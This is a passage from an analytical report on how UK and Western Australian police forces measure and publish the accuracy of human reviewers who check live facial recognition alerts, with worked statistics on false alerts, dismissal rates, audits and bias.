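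The force traced the mistake to the watchlist photograph. Someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original, which left the software with fewer pixels to compare. The force worked with Corsight, which makes the algorithm, to block images below a certain quality.

Staff also reran the stored video with the same watchlist and different thresholds. The force's usual threshold is 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. This is not comparable with the Met's 0.64 because the forces use different algorithms. At a threshold of 40, the system flagged the same five people and four more. The four looked like people on the watchlist, although staff could not be certain. If they were, the live system had missed about as many wanted people as it had found.

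Jennings wrote that the new filter would prevent a repeat. But in August 2025 the force had three more false alerts in nine days, and they did not all have the same cause:

- On 18 August, the watchlist image was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the system should have rejected it.
- On 23 August, the image was 9 kilobytes and the score was 55.19, barely above the threshold. The two people looked very similar.
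- On 26 August, the image was 216 kilobytes, well above the recommended size, but it showed a missing child from the side. The score was 75.46, and again the two people looked alike.

The force stopped using LFR that day. It then required faces in watchlist images to be at least 100 pixels wide and raised the minimum for a live face from 50 pixels to 60. These changes should exclude tiny images like the first, but a large side view could still get through. A slightly higher threshold would have prevented the second alert but not the third.

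Jennings lists the changes made in response to these alerts, and none concerned the people reviewing them. He reports that the faces looked similar, which may explain why officers accepted the matches, but he does not say how long anyone compared them or whether anyone had doubts. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the force told its advisers that poor-quality images were the main cause of its false alerts. That may be true, but in each case where officers stopped the wrong person, a reviewer had also failed to catch the error.

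The false alerts were only one reason for the pause. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, linked it to a University of Cambridge test in which the software recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than white people. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks.

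Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. The force scanned 353,000 faces over the next 22 deployments without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is weak evidence that the changes helped, because the force had recorded only four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces before the pause. At that rate, 353,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, so the force had a better than even chance of recording none even if the changes had no effect.

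### Which mistakes can the log reveal?

A reviewer can dismiss or accept an alert, and the match can be right or wrong. The table shows what the police learn in each case.

| Decision | The match is right | The match is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer dismisses the alert | A wanted person leaves. The log shows a false alert, and nobody discovers the mistake. | The reviewer has caught an error. The log shows a false alert, but nobody confirms it. |
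| Officers engage the person | An identity check confirms a true alert. | An identity check reveals a confirmed false alert. |

The police can observe both outcomes in the bottom row if officers find the person and can identify them. In the top row, they know only how many alerts the reviewer dismissed. Under the College of Policing definitions, every dismissed alert is a false alert, so when a reviewer dismisses a genuine match, the force records the reviewer's mistake as a software error.

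Suppose a deployment produces 100 alerts. The reviewer dismisses 20, and officers engage the people flagged in the other 80. Of those people, 78 are on the watchlist and two are not. The log would be the same in all three cases below.

| Dismissals that were correct | Alerts that were right | False matches the reviewer caught | True matches the reviewer turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 78% | 20 of 22 (91%) | 0 of 78 |
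| 5 of 20 | 93% | 5 of 7 (71%) | 15 of 93 (16%) |
| 0 of 20 | 98% | 0 of 2 | 20 of 98 (20%) |

A force that accepts its log as accurate will always assume the first case, which makes the reviewer look as good as possible and the software as bad as possible. In the third case, the software is excellent and the reviewer does only harm. The force might then raise the threshold to remove the 20 "false alerts" and miss even more of the people it is looking for.

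An independent test of the software can show whether a log is plausible. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Essex algorithm at a threshold of 55 with 18,000 people on the watchlist, about one in 5,700 passers-by triggered a false alert. Essex watchlists average about 2,000 people. If false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, the 2.6 million faces scanned before the pause should have produced about 50 false alerts. The force recorded four, and officers had approached the wrong person in at least three of those cases.

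Operators may have dismissed dozens of alerts that the published total leaves out. The software may also have performed better in Essex than in the test, or the count of faces may include the same people several times. The public figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened, but the force's own logs might be.

Essex Police's figures since April show that officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts, which leaves 30 unexplained. The force defines a false alert as one that either the operator or a later engagement shows to be wrong. If it applied that definition, its total of zero false alerts means that operators judged none of the 30 to be wrong. Officers may have lost some of these people in the crowd or decided that an approach wasn't worthwhile. The Home Office's count of alerts without an engagement would also combine all these cases, so it would be more useful if it were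 split by reason.

### Is a high dismissal rate a good sign?

One possible way to judge reviewers is by how often they overrule the software, since a reviewer who never does so may not be looking. Official guidance on automated decisions sometimes takes this view. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites British and European documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, organisations should treat the decisions as solely automated.

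The right dismissal rate depends on how many alerts are wrong. If ten of 1,000 alerts are wrong, a perfect reviewer dismisses only those ten, or 1%. Someone who dismisses every hundredth alert without looking has the same rate but will usually catch none of the ten. If half the alerts are wrong, a reviewer who dismisses 20% lets many mistakes through, even though that rate would make the reviewer look independent.

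Green adds that people often make decisions worse when they overrule algorithms. Most of his evidence comes from other kinds of decision, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, but the warning applies here too. If supervisors expected operators to reject a certain share of alerts, operators could meet the target by rejecting true matches, which would appear in the log as caught errors.

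### How many false alerts would prove that reviewers are good?

Suppose a force somehow knows which of its alerts are false, and its reviewers have caught all ten. Their success rate is 100%, but their true ability could be much lower. If *q* is the chance that they catch any one false alert, the chance that they catch all *n* is *q*ⁿ. The lowest value of *q* that would still give them at least a 5% chance of a perfect record is

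0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten alerts, this figure, called the one-sided 95% lower bound, is about 74%. The force can be fairly confident that its reviewers catch at least 74% of false alerts, but it can't rule out that they miss a quarter.

| False alerts, all caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the reviewers catch only nine out of ten, the lower bound drops sharply, to about 61%. The calculation also assumes that each alert is a separate test of equal difficulty. If the same bad photograph caused ten false alerts, the force would learn little more from them than from one.

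Accurate software makes this harder because it gives reviewers few errors to catch. The Met counted ten false alerts in a year, so it would need about six years to collect 59, and by then it would probably have changed its algorithm, threshold or staff. The court evidence about the Met in 2025 also covers too few false alerts. Even if reviewers caught exactly four of the 12, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

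### Can a force test reviewers with known answers?

The quickest way for a force to get more cases is to add test alerts to the operator's queue, using images of volunteers whose identities it knows. Some pairs would show look-alikes whom the software had wrongly matched, and others would show the same person twice. Both kinds are necessary, because an operator who dismissed everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false matches. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags.

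The main danger of the test is that an operator could accept a planted match and radio a description, leading an officer to stop a passer-by in a similar coat. The system should therefore reveal the test as soon as the operator records an answer, before any message can reach officers on the street. A force would also have to forbid the early radio descriptions that operators gave in the London trials, or run its tests when no officers are waiting to respond.

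Planted alerts take up time and may also change how operators behave. An operator who suspects a test may look harder than usual or dismiss a real alert as another test. False matches are also easier to spot when they are more common, so the results could make operators look more careful than they are on an ordinary day. A force could reduce this effect by planting only a few alerts per shift and combining results from many operators, but it would then learn about the group rather than each operator.

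None of this tests the engagement officer. To do that, a force could find a volunteer who looks like someone on a test watchlist and agrees to be approached, then have the volunteer walk past the cameras. Officers might still stop the wrong passer-by, so a supervisor would have to follow the volunteer and be ready to intervene.

### What do police volunteers on a watchlist test?

Forces already put staff on a Blue Watchlist and send them past the cameras, but this mainly tests how often the software recognises people it should. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* advises forces not to focus too much on improving this rate, because doing so can produce more false alerts than staff can manage.

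The results can also vary a great deal. The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past live cameras in Essex in February 2025. Biometric Update reported that the software recognised just over half of those on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory used video from earlier deployments in London and Wales and found that the software recognised 89% at the same threshold. Within that test, the rate was 93% at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% at Oxford Circus on another. Essex Police's advisory committee suggested that the two teams meet to work out why their results differed.

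Making volunteers' alerts look like any others would be a small change to these tests, and it would make them useful for checking reviewers. Every alert for a volunteer on the list is a known true match, so the log would show how often reviewers wrongly dismissed true matches, which ordinary logs cannot show. Officers would need to know how to end an approach as soon as a volunteer identified themselves.

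Operators may recognise colleagues who volunteer for these tests, which makes the comparison much easier. A force could borrow volunteers from elsewhere, but they would still know about the cameras and have no reason to hide. The tests also provide no false matches, so they can't show whether a reviewer would protect an innocent person.

### What can a second look at real alerts add?

Test alerts may not resemble the ones that officers receive. A force could instead give a sample of real alerts to a skilled reviewer who does not know the score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include dismissed alerts, since nobody has checked those. If the second reviewer thought that several dismissed alerts showed the right person, the force might be recording human mistakes as software errors in its log.

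The second reviewer can be wrong too. Both reviewers could mistake a man for his brother, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Good reviewers can also be slow. At the pace of the forensic examiners in Towler and colleagues' study, 30 alerts would take about 13 hours, so a force would probably have to use super-recognisers for most of the sample and examiners only for the disagreements.

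Body-worn video can show what happened once officers approached someone. A supervisor could check whether the officer looked at the images first, what the officer said about the person's right to leave, and how quickly the officer responded to evidence that the match was wrong. In Shaun Thompson's case, video might show whether he produced his passport photograph before or after officers asked for his fingerprints. But body-worn video records little of what the operator did in the van and nothing about people officers didn't approach. It also adds to the personal data that police hold about someone they may have stopped by mistake.

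Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An operator may explain that the alerts arrived too quickly, that a colleague sounded certain, or that the sun made every face look washed out. Interviews are more useful when they take place soon after the deployment and cover particular alerts, including ones the operator dismissed. But people often don't know what influenced them. Green cites experiments in which an algorithm's advice changed how people weighed the evidence without their noticing. So an operator who sincerely says that the score made no difference may be mistaken.

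### Why might operators keep their doubts to themselves?

Logs and interviews depend on operators being honest about uncertainty, and operators may have good reasons not to be. If an operator writes "not sure" and an officer then stops the wrong person, the note becomes evidence that the operator should have spoken up, so an operator who accepts an alert is safer writing "clear match". Dismissing an alert also carries a risk, because if the person later commits a crime, the log shows who dismissed the alert.

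Green argues that rules on human oversight shift the blame from the people who chose the system to the people operating it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who had made mistakes but had not chosen the software.

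The Home Office trains operators to understand that they are accountable for their actions. Accountability is reasonable when an operator accepts a match without looking, but it could also discourage an honest operator from admitting doubt. Green's argument is about government algorithms in general, and he does not measure how often LFR operators keep quiet about their doubts, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

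A force could make it easier for operators to speak up by letting them report concerns to someone outside the deployment's chain of command. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, while still acting against people who ignore procedure. The Essex advisory committee recommended training that would let officers question the project based on their experience of deployments. Its recommendation covered all officers at a deployment, and those who approach people may notice problems that nobody in the van can see.

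### How can anyone audit an alert after the images are gone?

Many of these checks require someone to look at the images again. Under the Home Office procedure, staff must delete all personal data from an alert as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours. The authorising officer might not receive the deployment record until a month later. By then, the officer can read that the operator dismissed an alert but can't see whether the faces matched.

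Other police have longer to delete false alerts. The College of Policing's guidance says that forces should do so as soon as possible and within 31 days, Professional Security reported. Essex Police also delete their video within 31 days. They needed stored video to rerun the Southend deployment and discover the four people they may have missed. Immigration Enforcement could not repeat that exercise, because its procedure rules out using CCTV during deployments.

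Deleting the images quickly protects people whom the software wrongly matched. They have done nothing to justify being in a police file, yet they would make up most of an archive of false alerts. Officers could misuse the archive, or a later search of it could turn the same innocent person into a suspect. But quick deletion can also hurt these people. If a man complains a week after officers stopped him, the police may no longer have the images that would show how poor the match was.

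The Home Office's compromise is to keep anonymised demographic data about false alerts. These data could show that most false alerts involve one ethnic group, but not whether a careful reviewer would have rejected them. Staff also assign the demographic categories based on their own perception, so nobody can check them once the images are gone.

A blind review within the first 24 hours would avoid most of this conflict. The force would need a second reviewer on duty that day, but it would not have to keep the images longer. It could then keep the two reviewers' answers, the score, the time each reviewer took and the features they compared, without any image or name. The force could keep images of volunteers for longer if the volunteers agreed. For disputed stops, it could offer to keep the images until the person stopped had decided whether to complain.

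An outside auditor depends on the records a force has kept. According to Local Government Lawyer, the ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces after auditing their use of facial recognition, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Such an audit can establish whether a force keeps proper logs and deletes data on time. To judge how well its officers compare faces, the auditor would need either the images or the results of a test.

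### Should a force have to prove that the check works first?

Green would want this evidence before a system is deployed. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. By human oversight he means a person's judgement about a particular result, which includes an officer's review of an alert. He found that policymakers usually assumed people could do this, while most of the research suggested they could not do it reliably. One of his examples is the London trials.

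His second objection is that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it reassures politicians and the public that a flawed system is safe. An agency can then adopt software that it would otherwise have had to improve or reject. Green argues that policymakers who trust an algorithm only if people regularly overrule it should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it for important decisions. They would have to show that it suits the task and produce evidence that the human check works and that people make better decisions with the algorithm than without it. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. If the evidence was too weak, the agency could not use the algorithm in its decisions.

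Jennings lists tests of Essex Police's facial recognition software by two American agencies, the University of Cambridge, the National Physical Laboratory and the force itself. As he describes them, none measured how accurately officers review alerts. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) defines accuracy by how often the system recognises people on the watchlist and how often it wrongly flags others. A force could therefore score well on both measures even if its officers accepted every alert.

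Much of what Green demands is feasible. A force that tries out products on its own reviewers before buying one, as suggested earlier, could present the pairs as realistic alerts and allow only a few seconds for each. If the reviewers caught all of 59 false matches, the force could claim a detection rate of at least 95% on pairs of that kind. It would be much harder to test in advance what officers do on a crowded street, so some of the evidence would have to come from a limited trial. Testing also takes time, during which police may miss people they could have found.

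Police could reply that removing the human check would be worse. Without reviewers, officers in the London trials might have tried to stop people even after obviously wrong alerts. The lack of proof that the reviewers were good would be a poor reason to send officers after every alert.

Green agrees that governments should not leave decisions to algorithms without human oversight. He objects to using human review to justify adopting a system. The police don't answer that objection in their reply, because a force can also choose not to use LFR. Their reply is a good argument for keeping reviewers wherever the cameras are already running.

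His objection is strongest when the software is poor. Detroit's police chief admitted that his force's system was wrong 96% of the time, so the force depended almost entirely on investigators to catch its errors. British forces now report very few false alerts from LFR, and they could defend it mainly on the accuracy of the software and the strictness of the threshold. They would then have to describe the officer's review as an extra precaution of unknown strength, which is a weaker claim than the government's that the review makes a wrongful arrest far less likely.

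## What should be published, and what do the published figures show?

People outside the police cannot test reviewers or read the operators' logs, so they have to judge the human check from the figures that forces publish. British forces publish a good deal, but most of it describes the software. The few figures that could describe the officer's decision are hard to interpret.

### What do the deployment records contain?

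The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, watchlist length, threshold and estimated number of faces for each deployment. The entries from 6 January to 16 October add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. The threshold was 0.64 throughout.

The log also sorts alerts into the College of Policing's four categories. About 2,800 were confirmed true alerts, 49 were true but unconfirmed, and 17 were confirmed false alerts. The fourth category, for alerts that the operator judged wrong from the images alone, is zero in every row.

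Those zeros could mean that nobody rejected an alert in more than nine months, and that officers approached all 17 people whom the software wrongly flagged. If so, reviewers caught none of the software's known errors. Reviewers who could catch even 16% of false alerts would have had only about a 5% chance of missing all 17.

Reviewers are unlikely to have agreed with the software all 2,878 times. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study rejected a third of true matches, and even much better reviewers would surely reject a few. Officers also seem to have held back sometimes in the year to September 2025. Of the ten people wrongly flagged, they spoke briefly to six and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The 2026 log may leave out alerts that operators dismiss, or it may count an error as "confirmed" when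 an operator was certain of it from the screen. Without a footnote explaining which alerts are included and what "confirmed" means, the log does not show whether reviewers catch any errors.

The "no action" column is just as ambiguous. It covers 1,051 alerts, more than a third of the total, and the Notting Hill Carnival figures suggest that it includes people whom officers stopped and then let go. The log lists eight deployments there on 30 and 31 August, with 129 arrests, 17 "other" outcomes and 76 cases of "no action". Police stopped 86 registered sex offenders there and arrested seven of them for breaches, as described earlier. If officers arrested none of the other 79 for anything else, at most 17 of them can be in the "other" column, so at least 62 of the 76 "no action" cases must be people whom officers stopped.

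Greater Manchester Police is a newer user of LFR. Its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has the same columns for alerts and outcomes as the Met's log, but none for the threshold. The two forces may fill them in differently. On 12 December 2025, the Manchester cameras raised 15 alerts, which led to one arrest and 12 "other" outcomes, with none recorded as "no action". In the Met's log, "no action" is more than three times as common as "other". The difference may arise because Manchester officers record a check on a sex offender's conditions as "other" and London officers do not.

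Neither record has a column for the number of people officers approached, or for the ethnicity, age or sex of the people flagged. Greater Manchester Police have said they misidentified only one person, a white woman at the Manchester Marathon, in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026). It is unclear from this whether an officer approached her or an operator spotted the mistake first.

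Two claims about South Wales Police's results are easy to confuse. Nation.Cymru reported that by August 2025 the force had gone six years without a false alert, over more than 80 deployments. Peskett (2025), in *Millions spent by force on facial recognition*, reported that no alert had led to an "incorrect intervention" in five years. The first claim is about the software alone, whereas the second also covers the officers and would still be true if the software had made many mistakes and operators had caught them all.

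If the stronger claim is right, South Wales reviewers had no false alerts to catch, so the record can't show how well they catch them. Peskett also reports 93 arrests by the force in more than 150 deployments since 2017. Arrests help show what the police gained from the system, but not how carefully anyone compared the faces.

### Should a force count wrong alerts per face or per alert?

Police in Western Australia trialled LFR between 22 June and 31 October 2026. The final results, in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), include nine incorrect alerts. The force divides nine by the 1,380,882 faces scanned to get 0.00065%, which it describes as "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". As a share of the 292 alerts, the figure is 3.1%.

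The table shows both calculations for the trial and for the Met. The figures for the first three months come from Eurasia Review. The Met's alert figures for 2024–25 come from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

| Period | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
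| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Met, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |

Both percentages are correct, but the first matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the van, and the second matters to an officer with an alert on the screen.

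The per-alert figure depends on the crowd as well as the software, as in the earlier worked example. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts. If the trial's nine wrong alerts were spread evenly over the faces scanned, one or two of them would have come from the show. About 10% of alerts there would then have been wrong, compared with about 3% at the other deployments. An officer at the show would have had good reason to check each alert more carefully, even though the software performed no worse there.

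The same effect helps explain why the Met's figure is about a fifth of Western Australia's per alert but more than half of it per face. In 2026 the Met had one alert for about every 1,600 faces, and Western Australia had one for every 4,700. The Met's extra correct alerts make the wrong ones a smaller share of its total. The forces' watchlists, cameras and thresholds may differ too, so neither percentage is a fair way to rank their software.

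Small counts can also make either rate vary widely. In the first week of the Western Australian trial, two of 33 alerts were wrong, or 6%, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. After the first three months, one of the remaining 83 was wrong, or 1%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

A third rate, the share of all approaches that were to the wrong person, would better show what happens to people on the street. The Met spoke to six people after false alerts in 2024–25, but nobody can calculate the rate without the total number of approaches. It would be about 0.3% if officers approached everyone flagged by the other 2,067 alerts, and higher if they approached fewer people.

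*A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) proposes a related measure, "officer precision", the share of confirmed matches that turn out to be correct. It is most useful next to the share of all alerts that are correct, because the difference shows what the reviewers added. In the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, eight of the 42 alerts proved correct, or 19%. Officers checked the identity of 22 people, and eight of those matches were correct, or 36%, so the reviewers had raised the share of correct matches by rejecting some alerts.

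Officer precision in the Met's 2026 log is about 99.4%. Officers would have had almost the same precision if they had approached everyone the software flagged, so the figure is little evidence that they reviewed the alerts well.

The number of faces scanned is still worth publishing because it gives a rough idea of how many people the cameras affect, though someone who walks past twice may be counted twice. OIC WA (2026), the office of Western Australia's information commissioner, points out that scanning a face collects personal information even if the police keep it only briefly.

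Western Australia's published totals show little about what the officers did. They don't show how many of the nine wrongly flagged people the officers approached, and the force describes its threshold only as "conservative". Its breakdown lists 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders, ten people identified for welfare reasons and nine incorrect alerts. These categories cover at most 287 of the 292 alerts, so at least five have no stated outcome. The force is now evaluating its own trial.

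### What can ten false alerts show about race?

BBC News reported that eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The force called this "a very small sample size" and said any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on who walked past the cameras. The table shows how often chance would produce at least eight if the software were equally likely to wrongly flag any passer-by.

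| Black people as a share of passers-by | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |

By the usual 5% standard, the imbalance would be statistically significant unless nearly half or more of the passers-by were Black. The Met may have used another comparison, such as the ethnicity of everyone who triggered an alert. It needs to publish the comparison as well as the conclusion, because whether the imbalance in these ten alerts is significant depends on the comparison.

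Even a significant result would not show what caused the imbalance. The software might misidentify Black faces more often. The watchlist might include many Black people, which would give Black passers-by more chances to resemble someone on it. The Met might have sent its cameras to places where more Black people live, which is why the make-up of the crowd matters.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that the software treats everyone alike. If Black people make up 30% of passers-by and the software wrongly flags them at twice the rate of everyone else, they would account for 46% of false alerts on average. But with only ten false alerts, a standard one-sided test would detect the difference less than 30% of the time.

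More data would help, though slowly. The Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts in 2025, and there were 17 in 2026 up to mid-October. Combining all 29 would raise the chance of detecting the same difference to about a half. The 2026 log has no demographic columns, so outsiders can't do the combined calculation.

Independent tests can check the software on far more faces than a year of false alerts provides, but they cannot check the officers. To show whether officers treat some groups differently, a force would have to publish the ethnicity of both the people officers approached by mistake and the people reviewers correctly ruled out. The Met's 2024–25 figures could not have supported any conclusion, because there were only six people in one group and four in the other. Several forces would have to pool their results over several years.

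### What have outside auditors examined?

The ICO recently audited South Wales and Gwent together, Essex, Leicestershire, Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire. These are the five in its August 2026 report if the two Welsh forces count as one. The report's 107 recommendations concern both legal compliance and good practice.

Biometric Update reported that auditors at the Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire police forces reviewed policies and procedures, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. They rated both forces "reasonable" for live facial recognition, meaning there was reasonable assurance that the forces were complying with data protection law. They rated Greater Manchester only "limited" for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined staff roles.

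Across all the audits, the ICO asked for clearer senior oversight, better training and record-keeping, and checks on accuracy and bias, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It also wanted forces to make sure staff understood their roles. This matters for the human check because officers who don't know whether the final decision is theirs may leave it to someone else.

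These methods can show that a force has trained reviewers and tells them to check every alert, and inspecting records may show that someone did. But the auditors did not report testing whether reviewers could tell a true match from a false one. Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that, in the Welsh audit, the ICO credited the forces with oversight by trained staff that ensured "no decisions are solely automated", which could be true even if an officer agreed with every alert.

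One practice of the Welsh forces came closer to checking the decisions. They reviewed every retrospective search afterwards and reported the results to oversight meetings, according to Swansea Bay News' *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*. But the forces carried out these reviews themselves, and the searches did not involve decisions on the street.

Auditors who work mainly from documents and interviews also depend on what the police tell them. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned only the week before of bias in the algorithm used for Police National Database searches. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

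Radiya-Dixit's audit for the University of Cambridge was broader. She drew up questions on privacy, discrimination, accountability and oversight, and in summer 2022 applied them to three trials: live facial recognition in London and South Wales, and a phone app in South Wales. All three failed her minimum ethical and legal standards. One reason was that police had not ensured a reliable "human in the loop". Another was that the Met had published no demographic data on arrests resulting from its trial.

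The trials had ended by then, so she could not watch reviewers at work. Her audit shows which safeguards were missing but does not measure how often anyone accepted a false match. The forces have since changed their software and procedures, so her results are not an assessment of their current practice.

According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an investigation in New York found that the police department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. Police investigators also reportedly used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which broke the department's policy. The city's Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations. CaraComp sells face comparison software and takes these details from news reports, so the numbers warrant some caution.

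If they are right, reviewers skipped nearly 9,000 analyses, which nobody could have discovered by reading the policy. The count covers only whether a review took place, not whether the supervisors who reviewed the other two-thirds ever found a mistake.

### What would a useful public table contain?

A reader needs enough figures to follow alerts from the camera to what officers did on the street, and some evidence of whether the people reviewing the alerts were right. The table below lists the minimum, with values from the Met's 2026 log. A blank means the log has no usable figure.

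| Figure | What it describes | Met, 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Scale | 295 |
| Faces scanned (estimate) | Scale | 4.65 million |
| Images on the watchlist | Software setting | 14,874 to 18,800 |
| Threshold | Software setting | 0.64 |
| Alerts | Software | 2,878 |
| Alerts the operator dismissed | Human decision | |
| Alerts the engagement officer chose not to act on | Human decision | |
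| People lost in the crowd | Circumstances | |
| People approached after an alert | Human decision | |
| Wrong people approached | Software and human decision | 17 or fewer |
| People approached without an alert | Human decision | |
| Arrests | Outcome | 1,496 |
| Typical time spent on a review | Human decision | |
| Test: false matches that reviewers caught | Human decision | |
| Test: true matches that reviewers accepted | Human decision | |
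| Dismissed alerts that a second reviewer thought were right | Human decision | |
| Ethnicity, age and sex of people wrongly flagged, and of those approached | Software and human decision | |

Every row that describes only the human decision is blank. The row for dismissed alerts is blank because the zeros could mean either that operators dismissed no alerts or that the Met doesn't count dismissals in the log.

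If the Met could add only a few rows, it should start with the numbers of dismissals and approaches, because it could probably get them from records that operators already keep. These numbers would show how often officers departed from the software's suggestion, but only the tests and the second review could provide evidence of whether the officers were right to do so. A force should publish both test results together.

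Each column also needs a definition, and each year needs checked totals. The Met's log includes 13 alerts, across four deployments, that aren't counted in any of its four categories. On 1 October, the cameras at Uxbridge raised one false alert among 12,308 faces, or 0.008%, but the log gives the rate as 0.00008%, a hundred times too low. These look like clerical mistakes. Correcting them would hardly change the overall picture, but the printed percentage would badly mislead a reader about the Uxbridge deployment.

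Even official researchers can get the context wrong. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, links the Met's 2024–25 results to a threshold of 0.6, but according to the High Court's account, the Met had already moved to 0.64 by then. POST also counts 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts as true, which is the total minus the ten known errors, so any alert that officers never confirmed would be counted as true.

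### Are there good reasons to leave figures out?

The Met's point about sample size justifies interpreting its figures cautiously, but not leaving them out. If every force withheld its results until it had enough false alerts to draw a conclusion from its own data, nobody could combine results across forces. A force could publish its counts with a range of uncertainty and add to them each year.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A row showing one false alert, with the place, date, ethnicity and sex, could help someone identify the person flagged. Greater Manchester Police came close to publishing this much detail when they gave the ethnicity and sex of the only person they said they had misidentified and named the event where it happened. Publishing annual totals instead would reduce the risk, and forces with very few false alerts could publish their demographic figures jointly.

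A force might also worry about helping wanted people avoid its cameras. That would be a good reason not to announce when a deployment will be short of reviewers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the threshold, which the Met already publishes in every row. Knowing that the threshold is 0.64 would help a wanted person little, because they can't know what they would score.

Most of the figures in the table should take only modest extra work to produce. Operators who follow a procedure like the Home Office's already log their decisions and the outcomes, so someone would mainly have to add up the entries. Testing reviewers and giving dismissed alerts a second look would take more work, though a small force could reasonably share the tests with neighbouring forces.

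Publishing dismissal rates could also lead supervisors to treat them as a target, as described earlier. Publishing test results alongside them would make this harder, because operators who rejected true matches to reach the target would score worse on the test.
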